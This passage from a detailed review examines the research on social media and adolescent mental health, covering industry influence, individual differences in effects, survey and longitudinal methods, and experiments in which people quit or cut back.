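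Haidt accused several critics, including Aaron Brown, of applying the criminal standard of proof. Brown replied in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that Haidt had wrongly portrayed him as dismissing all social science.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski accept that governments must act on incomplete information and that values should play a part in the decision. They insist that scientists describe the evidence accurately, so that legislatures know when they are restricting social media as a precaution. Odgers does not require certainty before every reform either. She would change the platforms now, without proof that they cause depression.

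She does ask for evidence that a ban would work, and said in April 2026 that no study had tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. It is reasonable to want that evidence for a policy that takes something away from millions of people, but the same demand applies to drop-in centres. Paloma Llaneza, a Spanish lawyer among the experts whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted, sees a double standard in the Lind article. She says it rejects the experiments as support for a ban because they include no children, then uses them to conclude that the benefits of restriction are small or inconsistent. Perales agrees with the article that the evidence does not yet support bans, but calls the article an informed opinion piece.

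### What Meta and Google say

The companies' position overlaps with the sceptics' but is not the same. In March 2026, after a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, Meta called teenage mental health "profoundly complex" and said that it "cannot be linked to a single app". Google's spokesman said that YouTube is a streaming platform and "not a social media site", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

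Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* blames teen mental health problems on academic pressure, school safety, the pandemic, the opioid epidemic and other factors. It quotes Odgers on the danger of ignoring the real causes but leaves out her call for considerable reforms.

Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) also overstates what the National Academies found. Its committee wrote that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, but Meta says the committee showed that social media "does not have a population-level impact". Failing to find an effect in weak studies does not show that there is none. Social Media Today, a trade publication, compares Meta's wording with the committee's statement that some features can harm some young people's mental health.

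Meta also points out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with major depressive episodes fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while social media use rose or held steady. But Odgers warns her students about this kind of reasoning from trend lines, and 2021 was a pandemic year.

Meta is more guarded about addiction. One of its safety executives told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that she could not rule out addiction to Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. She believed the evidence so far showed only "problematic use", the usual term for use that a person cannot control and that interferes with sleep, school or relationships.

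### Who pays for the research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken money from them or collaborated with their staff. They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support.

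Papers on mental health were no more likely to have industry ties than other papers. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that company money draws attention towards users and away from products, but they cannot tell whether it changes researchers' interests or goes to researchers who already had those interests. They did not test whether researchers with ties reach conclusions more favourable to the companies. Two of the four researchers disclose small ties of their own, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018.

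Some leading sceptics have connections to the industry. Odgers sits on YouTube's Youth and Families Advisory Committee, as the Lind article discloses. Przybylski and his colleague Matti Vuorre contribute to a joint project of Meta and the Center for Open Science, a research nonprofit, and say that Meta had no power to approve their part in it. Vuorre has also served unpaid on a Meta panel. None of this shows that their findings are wrong. Mansfield and colleagues argue for more such collaboration because the companies hold the best data on what teenagers do online.

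The other side has interests too. Haidt has a bestselling book, and plaintiffs' lawyers hire expert witnesses. Llaneza, who criticised the Lind article's conflicts of interest, runs a consultancy in digital identity, a field that age checks draw on. She declared no conflict. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not look for interests of this kind.

The companies can also withhold their own research from the public. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper led by Bak-Coleman, notes that they employ large teams of researchers who have no obligation to share their work. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a 2020 Meta experiment, code-named Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta allege that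 it shut the research down because of this result. Meta replies that the study did not involve teenagers or Instagram, and that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them merely believed they felt better without it. Sceptics raise a similar objection to published experiments, but other researchers can examine those.

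## The view that harm depends on the person, the content and the kind of use

Haidt and his critics argue largely about average effects. Other researchers think the average misleads both sides because it combines teenagers whom social media hurts, teenagers whom it helps and many whom it barely affects. Patti Valkenburg, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and her colleagues have done much of the work to test this idea. Amy Orben has looked for the ages at which young people are most sensitive to social media. Official bodies hold looser versions of the view. The World Health Organization (2025) advised European governments that individual and environmental factors shape young people's experiences online, and that these experiences change over time.

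Suppose 100 teenagers rate their mood from 0 to 100 every day, and a researcher compares each teenager's mood on days of heavy social media use with their mood on days of light use.

| Teenagers | Number | Change in mood on heavy days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt | 10 | −9 | −90 |
| Unaffected | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Helped | 45 | +2 | +90 |
| **All** | **100** | **0** | **0** |

A researcher who published only the bottom row would report no effect, although one teenager in ten loses nine points. But the bottom row would look the same if social media affected nobody, so researchers have to measure individuals to tell the two cases apart.

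### Why one teenager and not another

According to Valkenburg and Jochen Peter's differential susceptibility model, a person's temperament, stage of development and social surroundings together determine how strongly media affect them, and in which direction. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) divide these influences into lasting ones, such as a habit of comparing oneself with others, and passing ones. For example, a girl might enjoy Instagram while she is in love and dread it after a break-up.

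*Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which cheerful Instagram posts made adolescents feel worse if they tended to compare themselves with others, and made the rest feel better.

### Asking the same teenagers again and again

To find out how individuals differ, researchers send short questionnaires to teenagers' phones and compare each teenager's answers only with their own at other times. A difficult home or a shy temperament cannot explain a link between social media use and mood in these comparisons, because it stays the same from day to day. A failed exam still could, because it may both upset a teenager and lead to more time on the phone.

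In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 adolescents aged 14 and 15 how happy they felt and how long they had just spent on three favourite apps, six times a day for a week. Van der Wal and colleagues gave 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 one set of questions each evening for 100 days in 2023.

| Study | Reports | Less happy | Little or no difference | Happier |
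|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens and colleagues, passive use | 2,155 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| van der Wal and colleagues, time spent | 44,211 | 64% | 24% | 11% |

Between the two, Beyens's group ran a three-week study that found 28% worse off, 26% better off and nearly half unaffected. The harmed share has ranged from a tenth to almost two-thirds, partly because the researchers counted harm differently. The 2020 team ignored correlations weaker than 0.10, while the 2025 team ignored only those weaker than 0.05. For a typical participant in the later study, a correlation of 0.05 means being roughly three-quarters of a point less happy, out of 100, on a day with about an hour and a half more social media than usual. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that social media contributes to mental health problems in most adolescents. Differences this small are weak support for that conclusion, especially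 as the teenagers reported their mood and their screen time on the same evening, so a bad day could have come before the extra use.

Van der Wal and colleagues measured happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and found mostly negative links with app use for 71% of TikTok users and 67% of YouTube users, but only 8% of Snapchat users. More than three-quarters of WhatsApp users felt closer to their friends on days when they used it more. Messaging may bring friends together, or people may message more on days when they already feel close. The YouTube result is odd, since it was the platform young adults regretted least in the Harris Poll. The Snapchat result shows a limit of the method, because daily questions about mood would miss the sextortion that Snapchat users report by the thousand.

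### Whether the groups are real

Sceptics object that sorting noisy data into three groups will produce three groups even if the people in them don't differ. In the diary study, each of the 479 teenagers filled in about 92 diaries, and a correlation calculated from 92 days typically misses the true value by about 0.10. If every teenager had the same true correlation between social media use and happiness, −0.08, which was the actual average, chance alone would put about 61% in the "less happy" group, 28% in the middle and 11% in the "happier" group. That is almost the published result.

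The teenagers may still have differed from one another. Van der Wal and colleagues used a multilevel model, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average when the data are thin, so noise alone should have produced much less spread than they found. But the percentages don't prove by themselves that people differ. Beyens and colleagues tested directly for individual differences in six analyses, covering all apps together, Instagram and WhatsApp, and found them in two.

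A better check is to measure the same people twice, as Pouwels and colleagues did with 297 pupils from one Dutch school, for three weeks in late 2019 and three weeks in June 2020. If social media reliably hurts some teenagers and helps others, the link between a pupil's social media use and well-being in the first round should predict the link in the second. The two were only weakly correlated, at 0.11 for happiness, 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for closeness to friends, whereas pupils' ordinary level of happiness was quite stable, with a correlation of 0.73. Only 3% of pupils showed a negative link with happiness in both rounds, and 9% showed one with self-esteem.

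Pouwels and colleagues take this to mean that the effects change within a person, but a sceptic would say there was little to measure. The study doesn't show which reading is right, because a lockdown fell between the rounds and the researchers had reworded their question about use. Either way, three weeks of questionnaires can't establish that a particular child is safe.

Comparing groups defined in advance avoids most of this difficulty. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) used a 2017 survey of 3,340 people aged 11 to 19 in which clinical raters had assessed each participant. Those with internalising conditions, such as anxiety or depression, spent more time on social media than those without a condition, compared themselves with others more and said that likes and comments affected their mood more. Those with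 conditions such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder differed from the group without a condition only in time spent. The survey was cross-sectional, so it cannot establish what caused these differences.

Depression may affect how people feel when they use social media more than how much they use it. Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, found that the depressed members of the 479-person diary sample, about one in six, posted as often and scrolled for as long as the others but reported feeling twice as insecure. Measuring only time spent would not show this difference. *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts*, a month-long study of 1,632 people, found that those who were depressed, lonely or dissatisfied with life also tended to feel worse after using social media than other people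 did.

Pouwels and colleagues, by contrast, found that pupils who started out with lower happiness, self-esteem or closeness to friends had more favourable links with social media half a year later. The study's second round came just after schools reopened, and lonely pupils may have gained most from social media when nobody could meet.

### Ages of greater sensitivity

Haidt and Rausch rest part of their case for a minimum age of 16 on Orben's work. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) followed 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21, who reported their social media use and life satisfaction once a year for up to seven years. At some ages, people who used social media more than was normal for them were less satisfied than expected a year later. These ages were 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, which Haidt and Rausch cite,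 and 19 for both sexes, when many people leave home or start work. The drops were small, between 0.07 and 0.13 of a standard deviation. Lower satisfaction also predicted slightly heavier use a year later, at every age.

The complaint about noisy subgroups applies less strongly here. Orben and colleagues estimated 22 effects, one for each sex at each age from 10 to 20. Chance alone would make about one look significant, but seven did, all of them negative. The windows lack clear boundaries, however. The estimate was −0.07 for girls of 13, inside the window, and −0.06 for girls of 16, outside it. The participants also estimated their own use, and the data end in 2018, before most British teenagers had TikTok.

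Other evidence on age is mixed. In an experiment with 194 people, reported in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024), a fall in likes lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression* followed children from 10 to 16 and found that changes in how much they posted, liked or commented did not predict later symptoms in either sex. However, that study did not measure what the children saw on social media.

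The windows would be awkward for lawmakers to use. Taken literally, they suggest different age limits for girls and boys, as *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* points out.

### What teenagers see, and whom it helps

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reviewed the research on adolescents and young adults in May 2026. Cabeza Martinez, Cortesi and Vlachos (2026) screened 4,188 records and kept 55 studies, 41 longitudinal and 14 experimental. Results for time spent on social media were mixed, often small, and sensitive to the statistical model. Problematic use, negative consequences and harmful experiences online were more consistently linked to poor mental health. The experiments were most informative about short-term changes in how people judge their own appearance, and their results for wider symptoms were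 less consistent. The reviewers concluded that policies aimed only at reducing time spent would be imprecise.

A team of British academics led by Orben reached a similar conclusion in the UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), which Rausch peer-reviewed. They found that what young people view can do good or harm, depending on its type. They also listed deaths among the documented harms, citing a coroner's 2022 report on Molly Russell, a 14-year-old London girl who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide. The coroner concluded that this material had contributed to her death.

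Researchers could not ethically assign children at random to see such material, so the evidence on it comes largely from inquests, interviews and surveys. Fassi and colleagues cite research on adolescents in hospital for suicidal behaviour, 30% of whom described comparing themselves unfavourably with people online, often over their bodies. *The Impact of Social Media on Adolescents' Eating and Sleeping Habits*, a 2025 review, links heavy Instagram use to eating problems but concludes that content matters more than the platform. All of this evidence leaves reverse causation open, since a girl with an eating disorder may seek out posts about thinness, though the posts could still harm her.

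The same clinical studies also found benefits. Adolescents receiving psychiatric care said they felt more connected. In one clinical sample, those who used social media less, including for messaging, had more suicidal thoughts over the next 30 days. They may have used it less because they were already withdrawing from friends, so the finding does not show that the apps protected them. But it is a reason not to assume that taking away a suicidal teenager's phone is the cautious choice.

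Lockdown provided a rough test of what social media does for isolated people. Dutch adolescents' in-person time with others fell from eight hours a weekday to two. Before lockdown, Pouwels and colleagues found no link on average between social media use and feeling close to friends. Just afterwards, the link was positive (0.09), and it had become more favourable for 58% of pupils.

Minority teenagers may benefit more from social media, as Pew's figures on support among Black teenagers suggest, but they may also be at greater risk. *Child safety online* (Fegert and Melchior, 2026), a report to the European Commission, lists ethnic and religious minorities and LGBTIQ+ young people among those who may be especially vulnerable to harm online.

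### The trouble with problematic use

Problematic use has some of the strongest links with poor mental health. A survey across 44 countries, cited in *Digital media balance and mental health*, found that the share of adolescents with problematic use rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022. Researchers who studied 43 countries wrote in an article carried by NDTV that the link between problematic use and wellbeing varies with where teenagers live and what resources they have.

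The measure of problematic use is disputed because it partly measures distress. Teenagers are typically asked whether they use social media to escape bad feelings, become upset without it, or quarrel with family over it, and those who answer yes to enough questions are classed as problematic users. A teenager who is depressed for some other reason may well say yes to all three. If a researcher then finds that problematic users are more depressed, part of the result arises because signs of distress were used to classify them.

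Orben's team left studies of problematic use out of their main review because, they said, researchers define the term inconsistently and cannot measure it objectively. Cabeza Martinez and colleagues included them but warned that problematic use overlaps with distress. Both choices are defensible. A teenager who cannot put the phone down and sleeps badly has a problem, whatever caused it, and whether to call it addiction is a separate question. But the strong link between problematic use and distress does not prove that one causes the other.

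### Whether this view lets the companies off

People who consider the platforms unsafe worry that saying harm depends on the child suits the companies, because the remedy then becomes resilience lessons and advice for parents, and the product stays as it is.

People who think harm varies from person to person can still support restrictions on platforms. Fegert and Melchior accept that harm depends on a child's age and circumstances, but they put the burden of proof on the providers. They want services with risky features or content to restrict access for under-13s in the European Union until the providers show that the services are safe by design. A researcher who studies how effects differ between people could also accept Haidt and Rausch's definition of an unsafe product without revising any results.

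The weakest part of the person-specific view is the remedy its supporters tend to favour. Van der Wal and colleagues recommend advice tailored to the individual, but sex, age and clarity of self-image did not reliably separate the teenagers with negative links from the rest. If nobody can identify in advance which teenagers will be hurt, making the product safer for everyone is more likely to help than counselling the vulnerable. An age limit would also avoid the need to identify them, but it would apply to the teenagers who benefit too. In the Dutch diaries, many of those were using Snapchat and WhatsApp to keep up with friends.

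## Surveys and long-term tracking: how strong the link is and which way it runs

Researchers who disagree about social media often use the same surveys. Their answers differ partly because they make different choices, such as which hours count as use, which feelings count as distress and which teenagers to compare.

### Running every version of an analysis

A researcher with four ways of measuring technology use, six ways of measuring wellbeing and two sets of background factors to adjust for can analyse one survey in 48 ways, and could publish only the most striking result. To address this, researchers using specification-curve analysis run every analysis they could defend and plot the results from most negative to most positive. The middle of the curve gives a typical result, and the spread shows how much the results depend on the researchers' choices.

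Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used this method in the 2019 study that gave sceptics the comparison with potatoes. According to *Screens Might Be as Bad for Mental Health as … Potatoes*, they ran about 20,000 analyses of the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000, and 41,338 of two American surveys. The typical result was a standardised coefficient between −0.01 and −0.04, meaning that a teenager one standard deviation above average in technology use was at most 0.04 of a standard deviation below average in wellbeing. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, Orben judged such effects "probably too small to warrant policy change".

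Researchers still have to choose which versions of the analysis to include, and the typical result depends on that choice. Twenge objects that the study counted watching television, and even owning a computer, as screen time. The wellbeing measures were also broad, and in the British data they included whether a child "shares readily with other children" and is "generally obedient".

In 2022 Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues applied the method again to the same three surveys. They looked at social media on its own, kept only internalising symptoms as the outcome and analysed girls and boys separately. Haidt and Rausch report typical coefficients of about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys, with most results for girls between −0.15 and −0.25. Squaring these coefficients gives a rough estimate of shared variance, about 4% for girls and less than 0.2% for boys.

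The two sides also disagree about what to adjust for. In *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* (2020), Twenge objects that several studies adjusted for things like physical activity, which social media may itself reduce. Doing so removes part of any harm from the estimate, as Ferguson's controls may also do. Parry and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show the opposite problem, that leaving out the right confounding factors biases the results. Both points are correct, and physical activity could be either a confounding factor or an effect of social media use. A specification curve cannot show which it is, because that depends on what causes what.

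### Whether separating outcomes is a correction

Hancock's 2022 review of 226 studies raises the same issue. His team combined all their outcomes, including depression, anxiety, life satisfaction and social wellbeing, into one measure of wellbeing. Its correlation with social media use was only 0.01. Haidt and Rausch quote the review's separate correlations as 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety, while After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* gives 0.12 and 0.13. Nobody has explained the difference, but it doesn't change the argument.

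Averages like this can hide both benefits and harms. When Hancock presented an early version of the work in 2019, he called social media "essentially a trade-off" between very small advantages and disadvantages, according to Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation*.

Haidt claims that social media causes anxiety and depression. A measure that mixes these with obedience and friendship is a poor test of that claim, so it is right to separate the outcomes. But a judgment of whether teenagers are better or worse off overall should also include the benefits, which Haidt and Rausch leave out when they call social wellbeing "not a mental wellbeing outcome".

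Separating girls from boys is more open to suspicion, because any large survey contains many subgroups and some will show a strong link by chance. The safest check is whether the difference appears in new data. Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) surveyed pupils in Greater Manchester. In each year, the correlation between social media use and symptoms was between 0.16 and 0.24 for girls and about 0.10 for boys. So the difference between the sexes looks real, though the correlations are small for both.

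### What an odds ratio means for one teenager

Haidt and Rausch also cite a pooled analysis of 26 studies, 21 of them cross-sectional, in which each extra daily hour of social media went with 13% higher odds of depression. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The increase compounds with each hour, so five extra hours a day go with odds about 1.84 times as high (1.13⁵).

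| Hours a day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of depression | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% | 17.0% |

The risk rises by 70%, less than the 84% rise in the odds. The gap grows when depression is more common. If a fifth of non-users are depressed, the same odds ratio raises the risk from 20% to about 32%, a rise of 58%. Haidt and Rausch say that average daily use goes with an increase of over 50% in the risk. At this odds ratio, that is correct if fewer than about 27% of non-users are depressed.

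The table rests on three assumptions. The first is that the link is causal. The figures describe what would happen to a teenager who took up social media only if it is, and most of the studies surveyed people just once, which cannot show this. The second is that the table and the surveys count the same kinds of use. Haidt and Rausch's five hours include about two hours of YouTube, but many surveys ask mainly about apps such as Instagram and TikTok. Without the YouTube hours, the risk in the table is about 14%. The third is that the first hour matters as much as the fifth.

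The Millennium Cohort Study shows a steeper rise in depression with social media use. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 10,904 of its 14-year-olds, in which those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than an hour. For girls, they calculate a ratio of 2.65, which is similar to the ratios for girls who slept less than seven hours (2.45) and for victims of online harassment (2.56), and well above the ratio for poverty (1.22). But these ratios aren't adjusted for other factors, so a girl who is harassed online, sleeps less than seven hours and uses social media for five or more hours a day counts towards all three of the larger ones.

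Orben and Przybylski found only a small correlation in data from the same cohort, which is consistent with heavy users having twice the risk of depression. Suppose 200 of 800 girls are heavy users, and 60 of them (30%) are depressed, compared with 90 of the other 600 (15%). Heavy users have twice the risk, yet the correlation between heavy use and depression is 0.17, and heavy use accounts for less than 3% of the variation in depression. The correlation is small because 140 of the 200 heavy users are not depressed and 90 of the 150 depressed girls are not heavy users.

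### Teenagers who use none at all

Less social media use does not always go with better wellbeing. HealthDay (2026) describes a study of 100,991 Australian pupils in grades 4 to 12, with data from 2019 to 2022, that found a U-shaped link. In grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users' odds of low wellbeing were 3.13 times those of moderate users for girls and 2.25 times for boys. In grades 10 to 12, non-users also did worse than moderate users. Their odds of low wellbeing were 1.79 times as high for girls and 3.00 times as high for boys, according to the abstract of the study, which Singh led.

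Adelaide University announced the result as a "sweet spot" of up to 12.5 hours of social media a week. But the researchers measured use only between 3 and 6 p.m. on weekdays, which is 15 hours a week at most, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026) notes in Reason. The heaviest group therefore averaged more than two and a half of those three hours a day, and "moderate" covered nearly everything below that. A boy who played football after school and then used social media until midnight could count as a non-user.

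The study also does not establish why non-users do worse. By 16, non-users are an unusual group, and some may have no accounts because they have few friends to follow. Twenge's 2020 article had reported that non-users are often slightly worse off than people who use technology for about an hour a day, which she took as a sign that heavy use is the problem.

In After Babel, Haidt offers a different explanation for unhappy non-users. A girl who quits Instagram while her friends stay on it may be worse off, even if they would all be happier without it. But surveys would also show unhappy non-users if social media simply helped people keep in touch.

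### What it means for use to predict depression

In studies that follow the same children over time, social media use "predicts later depression" if knowing a child's use this year improves a forecast of her symptoms next year, even after accounting for her symptoms this year. This doesn't establish that social media causes depression, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it.

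Such a forecast can be based on differences between people or on changes in one person's use, and much of the dispute about these studies comes from confusing the two. Suppose one girl spends four hours a day on social media every year and scores 10 on a symptom questionnaire, while another spends one hour and scores 5. More use goes with more symptoms when the girls are compared, but the gap may come from their families or temperaments. Now suppose the first girl goes up to five hours one year and scores 10 again the next. The change in her own use did not predict a change in her symptoms, however wide the gap between the two girls.

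Researchers usually separate these with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. They estimate each child's baseline for use and for symptoms, then test whether a year when a child uses social media more than usual is followed by a year when her symptoms are higher than usual, and whether the reverse is true. Two large teams have applied this model and reached opposite conclusions. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) used the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which recruited children at 21 sites across the United States.

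| | Nagata and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 11,876, United States | 25,629, Greater Manchester |
| Age at the start | 9 to 10 | about 12½ |
| Years of data | 2016 to 2022 | 2021 to 2023 |
| Who rated the symptoms | Caregivers | The pupils |
| Link between a child's usual use and usual symptoms | −0.01 | 0.27 (girls), 0.12 (boys) |
| More use than usual, then symptoms a year later | 0.03, 0.07, 0.09 | −0.01 (girls); −0.03, 0.00 (boys) |
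| More symptoms than usual, then use a year later | 0.00 | 0.01 (girls), about 0.02 (boys) |

In the last two rows, only the American 0.07 and 0.09 differ reliably from zero. So a rise in use came before a rise in symptoms in the American data but not in the Manchester data. Neither team found that symptoms came before heavier use.

The American effect is small. A coefficient of 0.09 means that children who went one standard deviation above their usual use had symptoms 0.09 of a standard deviation above their own norm a year later. That is less than a quarter of a point on the caregivers' questionnaire, where the average score was about 1.7. Nagata and colleagues call this a medium effect, because half of the effects in studies of this type are smaller than 0.07. Cheng and colleagues cite the same benchmark, but they also follow a rule that anything below 0.10 is probably meaningless. So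 if the Manchester pupils had shown the American result, the two teams would still have described it differently.

The children were also at different stages. The American children averaged 13 minutes of social media a day in the second survey and 73 minutes in the fourth, so the study mostly covers early use, often below the platforms' minimum age of 13. Part of the study took place during the pandemic, which could have raised both screen time and distress, more in some families than in others. The questionnaire changed halfway through from broad categories to hours, so the researchers converted the answers to a common scale.

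The Manchester study is good evidence that an extra hour a day at 13 does little to symptoms at 14. Even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error, five more hours a day than usual would raise a girl's symptoms a year later by only 0.07 of a standard deviation. The study is much weaker evidence about harm before 12, because its surveys began at 12 or 13, when most pupils were already using social media. If heavy use at 11 had made a girl lastingly more anxious, the model would treat that harm as a fixed difference between her and other pupils.

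Cheng and colleagues also separated posting and chatting from passive browsing and found similar results, except that boys who browsed more than usual in the first year had fewer symptoms in the second. Haidt and Rausch, whose report was nearly finished when the study appeared, say they asked for the data and learned they would have to wait several months.

### Comparing teenagers with one another over time

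Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, chose to compare different teenagers with one another rather than track changes within each one. They argue that governments want to know how many fewer teenagers would be depressed if fewer used social media heavily, and that changes within one person do not easily answer this. They surveyed 1,195 Melbourne children every year from about age 9 to 19. For each year, they compared teenagers who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one, adjusting for the previous year's symptoms, bullying, sleep, exercise, parental support and social media use.

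A year later, high depressive symptoms were more common among heavier users, by 6.3 per 100 (margin of error 2.7 to 9.9). The published ratio of 1.29 implies rates of roughly 28 per 100 among heavier users and 22 among lighter ones. The pooled odds ratio of 1.13 per hour would give about the same gap for a difference in use of just under three hours. The extra risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13, at 10.8 per 100 for girls and 7.2 for boys, and was about half that at older ages. Unlike in the Manchester figures, the overall increase was similar in both sexes.

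The researchers adjusted for factors measured the year before, so they avoided adjusting for things that social media had changed since. But they could not adjust for everything that makes one teenager use social media more than another, and they had to fill in missing data statistically for the 79% of participants who lacked at least one item. They also grouped non-users with people who used social media for up to an hour, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of keeping someone off it altogether.

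*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (2026), a British study, also found that heavier users had more symptoms, and that poor sleep did not fully explain the link. Imperial College London's *Children’s extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* reports the researchers' warning that social media use by itself may not be the cause, and notes that their data date from 2014 to 2018.

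### Whether distress comes first

After Babel checked the three sources that Odgers cited for her view that distress leads to social media use and not the reverse. One was Hancock's review, in which the tracking studies showed no effect in either direction. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, did find what Odgers described. Among 2,891 Finnish teenagers, depressive symptoms came before small rises in use, and not the other way round. But they measured how often the teenagers posted, chatted and followed friends, not their total hours.

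The third source was a study of 597 Canadian schoolchildren over one year. Depressed girls used social media more a year later (coefficient 0.13). Boys who used social media more were more depressed a year later (0.145), but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. After Babel is right that this is weak evidence that the influence runs only one way.

The newsletter's own count is also too high. It lists three better studies as finding that use came before depression. One is the American analysis in the table. Another is a 2019 study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which using social media for more than three hours a day was associated with a 60% higher risk of later internalising problems. The third used the same ABCD children, but tested only whether earlier traits came before heavier use. Anxious and depressed children did not go on to use social media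 more, while impulsive children did. That counts against Odgers, but it is not evidence that social media leads to depression. It also suggests a confounder, since impulsive children may run into other trouble as well.

The Manchester results alone make it hard to accept Haidt and Rausch's description of the tracking evidence as "clear and consistent". The evidence that distress drives heavier use is no stronger. A June 2026 study of young adolescents, *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, raises another possibility in its title, that how badly children took comparison with others came before rising symptoms, while how much they used social media did not.

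### How well teenagers report their own screen time

Nearly all these figures are based on teenagers' estimates of their own hours. The Manchester pupils, for example, estimated how long they spent on social media on a normal weekday in term time. Few people know this accurately, and different kinds of error bias the results in different directions.

Random errors in survey answers make a link look weaker than it is. If error accounts for half the variation in reported hours and a fifth of the variation in reported symptoms, a true correlation of 0.20 appears as about 0.13.

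Vijayakumar and colleagues note that adolescents also tend to report fewer hours than they actually spend. If everybody reported half their true hours, the correlation would not change, because heavy users would still report proportionally more than light users. But each reported hour would represent two real ones, so an odds ratio of 1.13 per reported hour would be about 1.06 per real hour.

A third kind of mistake can create a link where there is none. A miserable teenager may take a gloomy view of everything, and so overestimate her phone use as well as report more symptoms. In the ABCD study, caregivers rated the symptoms, which removes most of this problem, and the raw correlations between use and symptoms in the same year were only 0.02 to 0.06. But caregivers miss much of what their children feel, and the children were younger, so this comparison is only suggestive.

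Orben directly tested different measures of use and reports in *Discussion*, the closing chapter of the same thesis, that they agreed poorly with one another. In Orben's tests, the most negative links with wellbeing came from the usual questions, which ask people to look back and estimate their use. These gave correlations from −0.15 to 0.01. Time diaries rely less on memory. For *Digital engagement and adolescent wellbeing* (Yang, Opondo and colleagues, 2026), 3,288 members of the Millennium Cohort recorded what they were doing in each ten-minute slot of a day. This gives a fuller picture of that day, but that day may not represent a typical week.

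Random error most affects studies that follow changes within each person. Suppose 50% of the variation in reported hours comes from lasting differences between teenagers, 20% from real changes in their use and 30% from error. Once researchers remove the lasting differences, error makes up 60% of the variation that remains. This alone could explain some of the gap between the Manchester and Melbourne results.

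It cannot be the whole explanation, because in each of the first two surveys, the Manchester girls who reported more social media use than was normal for them also tended to report more symptoms than normal, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.09. A yearly questionnaire cannot show whether social media use lowered their mood, low mood led them to use social media more, or a bad week affected both answers.

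## Experiments in which people cut back or quit

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of which came first, because researchers choose at random who cuts back. In some experiments, participants limit their use, often to 30 minutes a day. In others, they stop completely or are paid to deactivate an account, which switches it off until they log back in.

People don't always do what researchers ask, so the effect of being told to quit can differ from the effect of quitting. Suppose researchers tell 100 people to quit and 100 others to carry on. Half of the first group quit and gain 4 points each on a mood scale, while the other half ignore the instruction and gain nothing. The first group's average gain is 2 points, which is the effect of the instruction. Dividing that by 0.5, the share who quit, gives 4 points, the effect of quitting. This calculation is valid only if the instruction doesn't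 change the scores of people who ignore it. It would be invalid if those people reported better moods because they knew what the researchers hoped to find.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiment before 2020 took place ahead of the 2018 American midterm elections. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had some Facebook users deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Adverts for the study reached 1.9 million people, of whom 2,897 were randomly assigned to deactivate or not. Those who deactivated reported better wellbeing, spent more time with family and friends, watched more television alone, and became less politically polarised. After the experiment they still used Facebook much less and put a lower money value on it.

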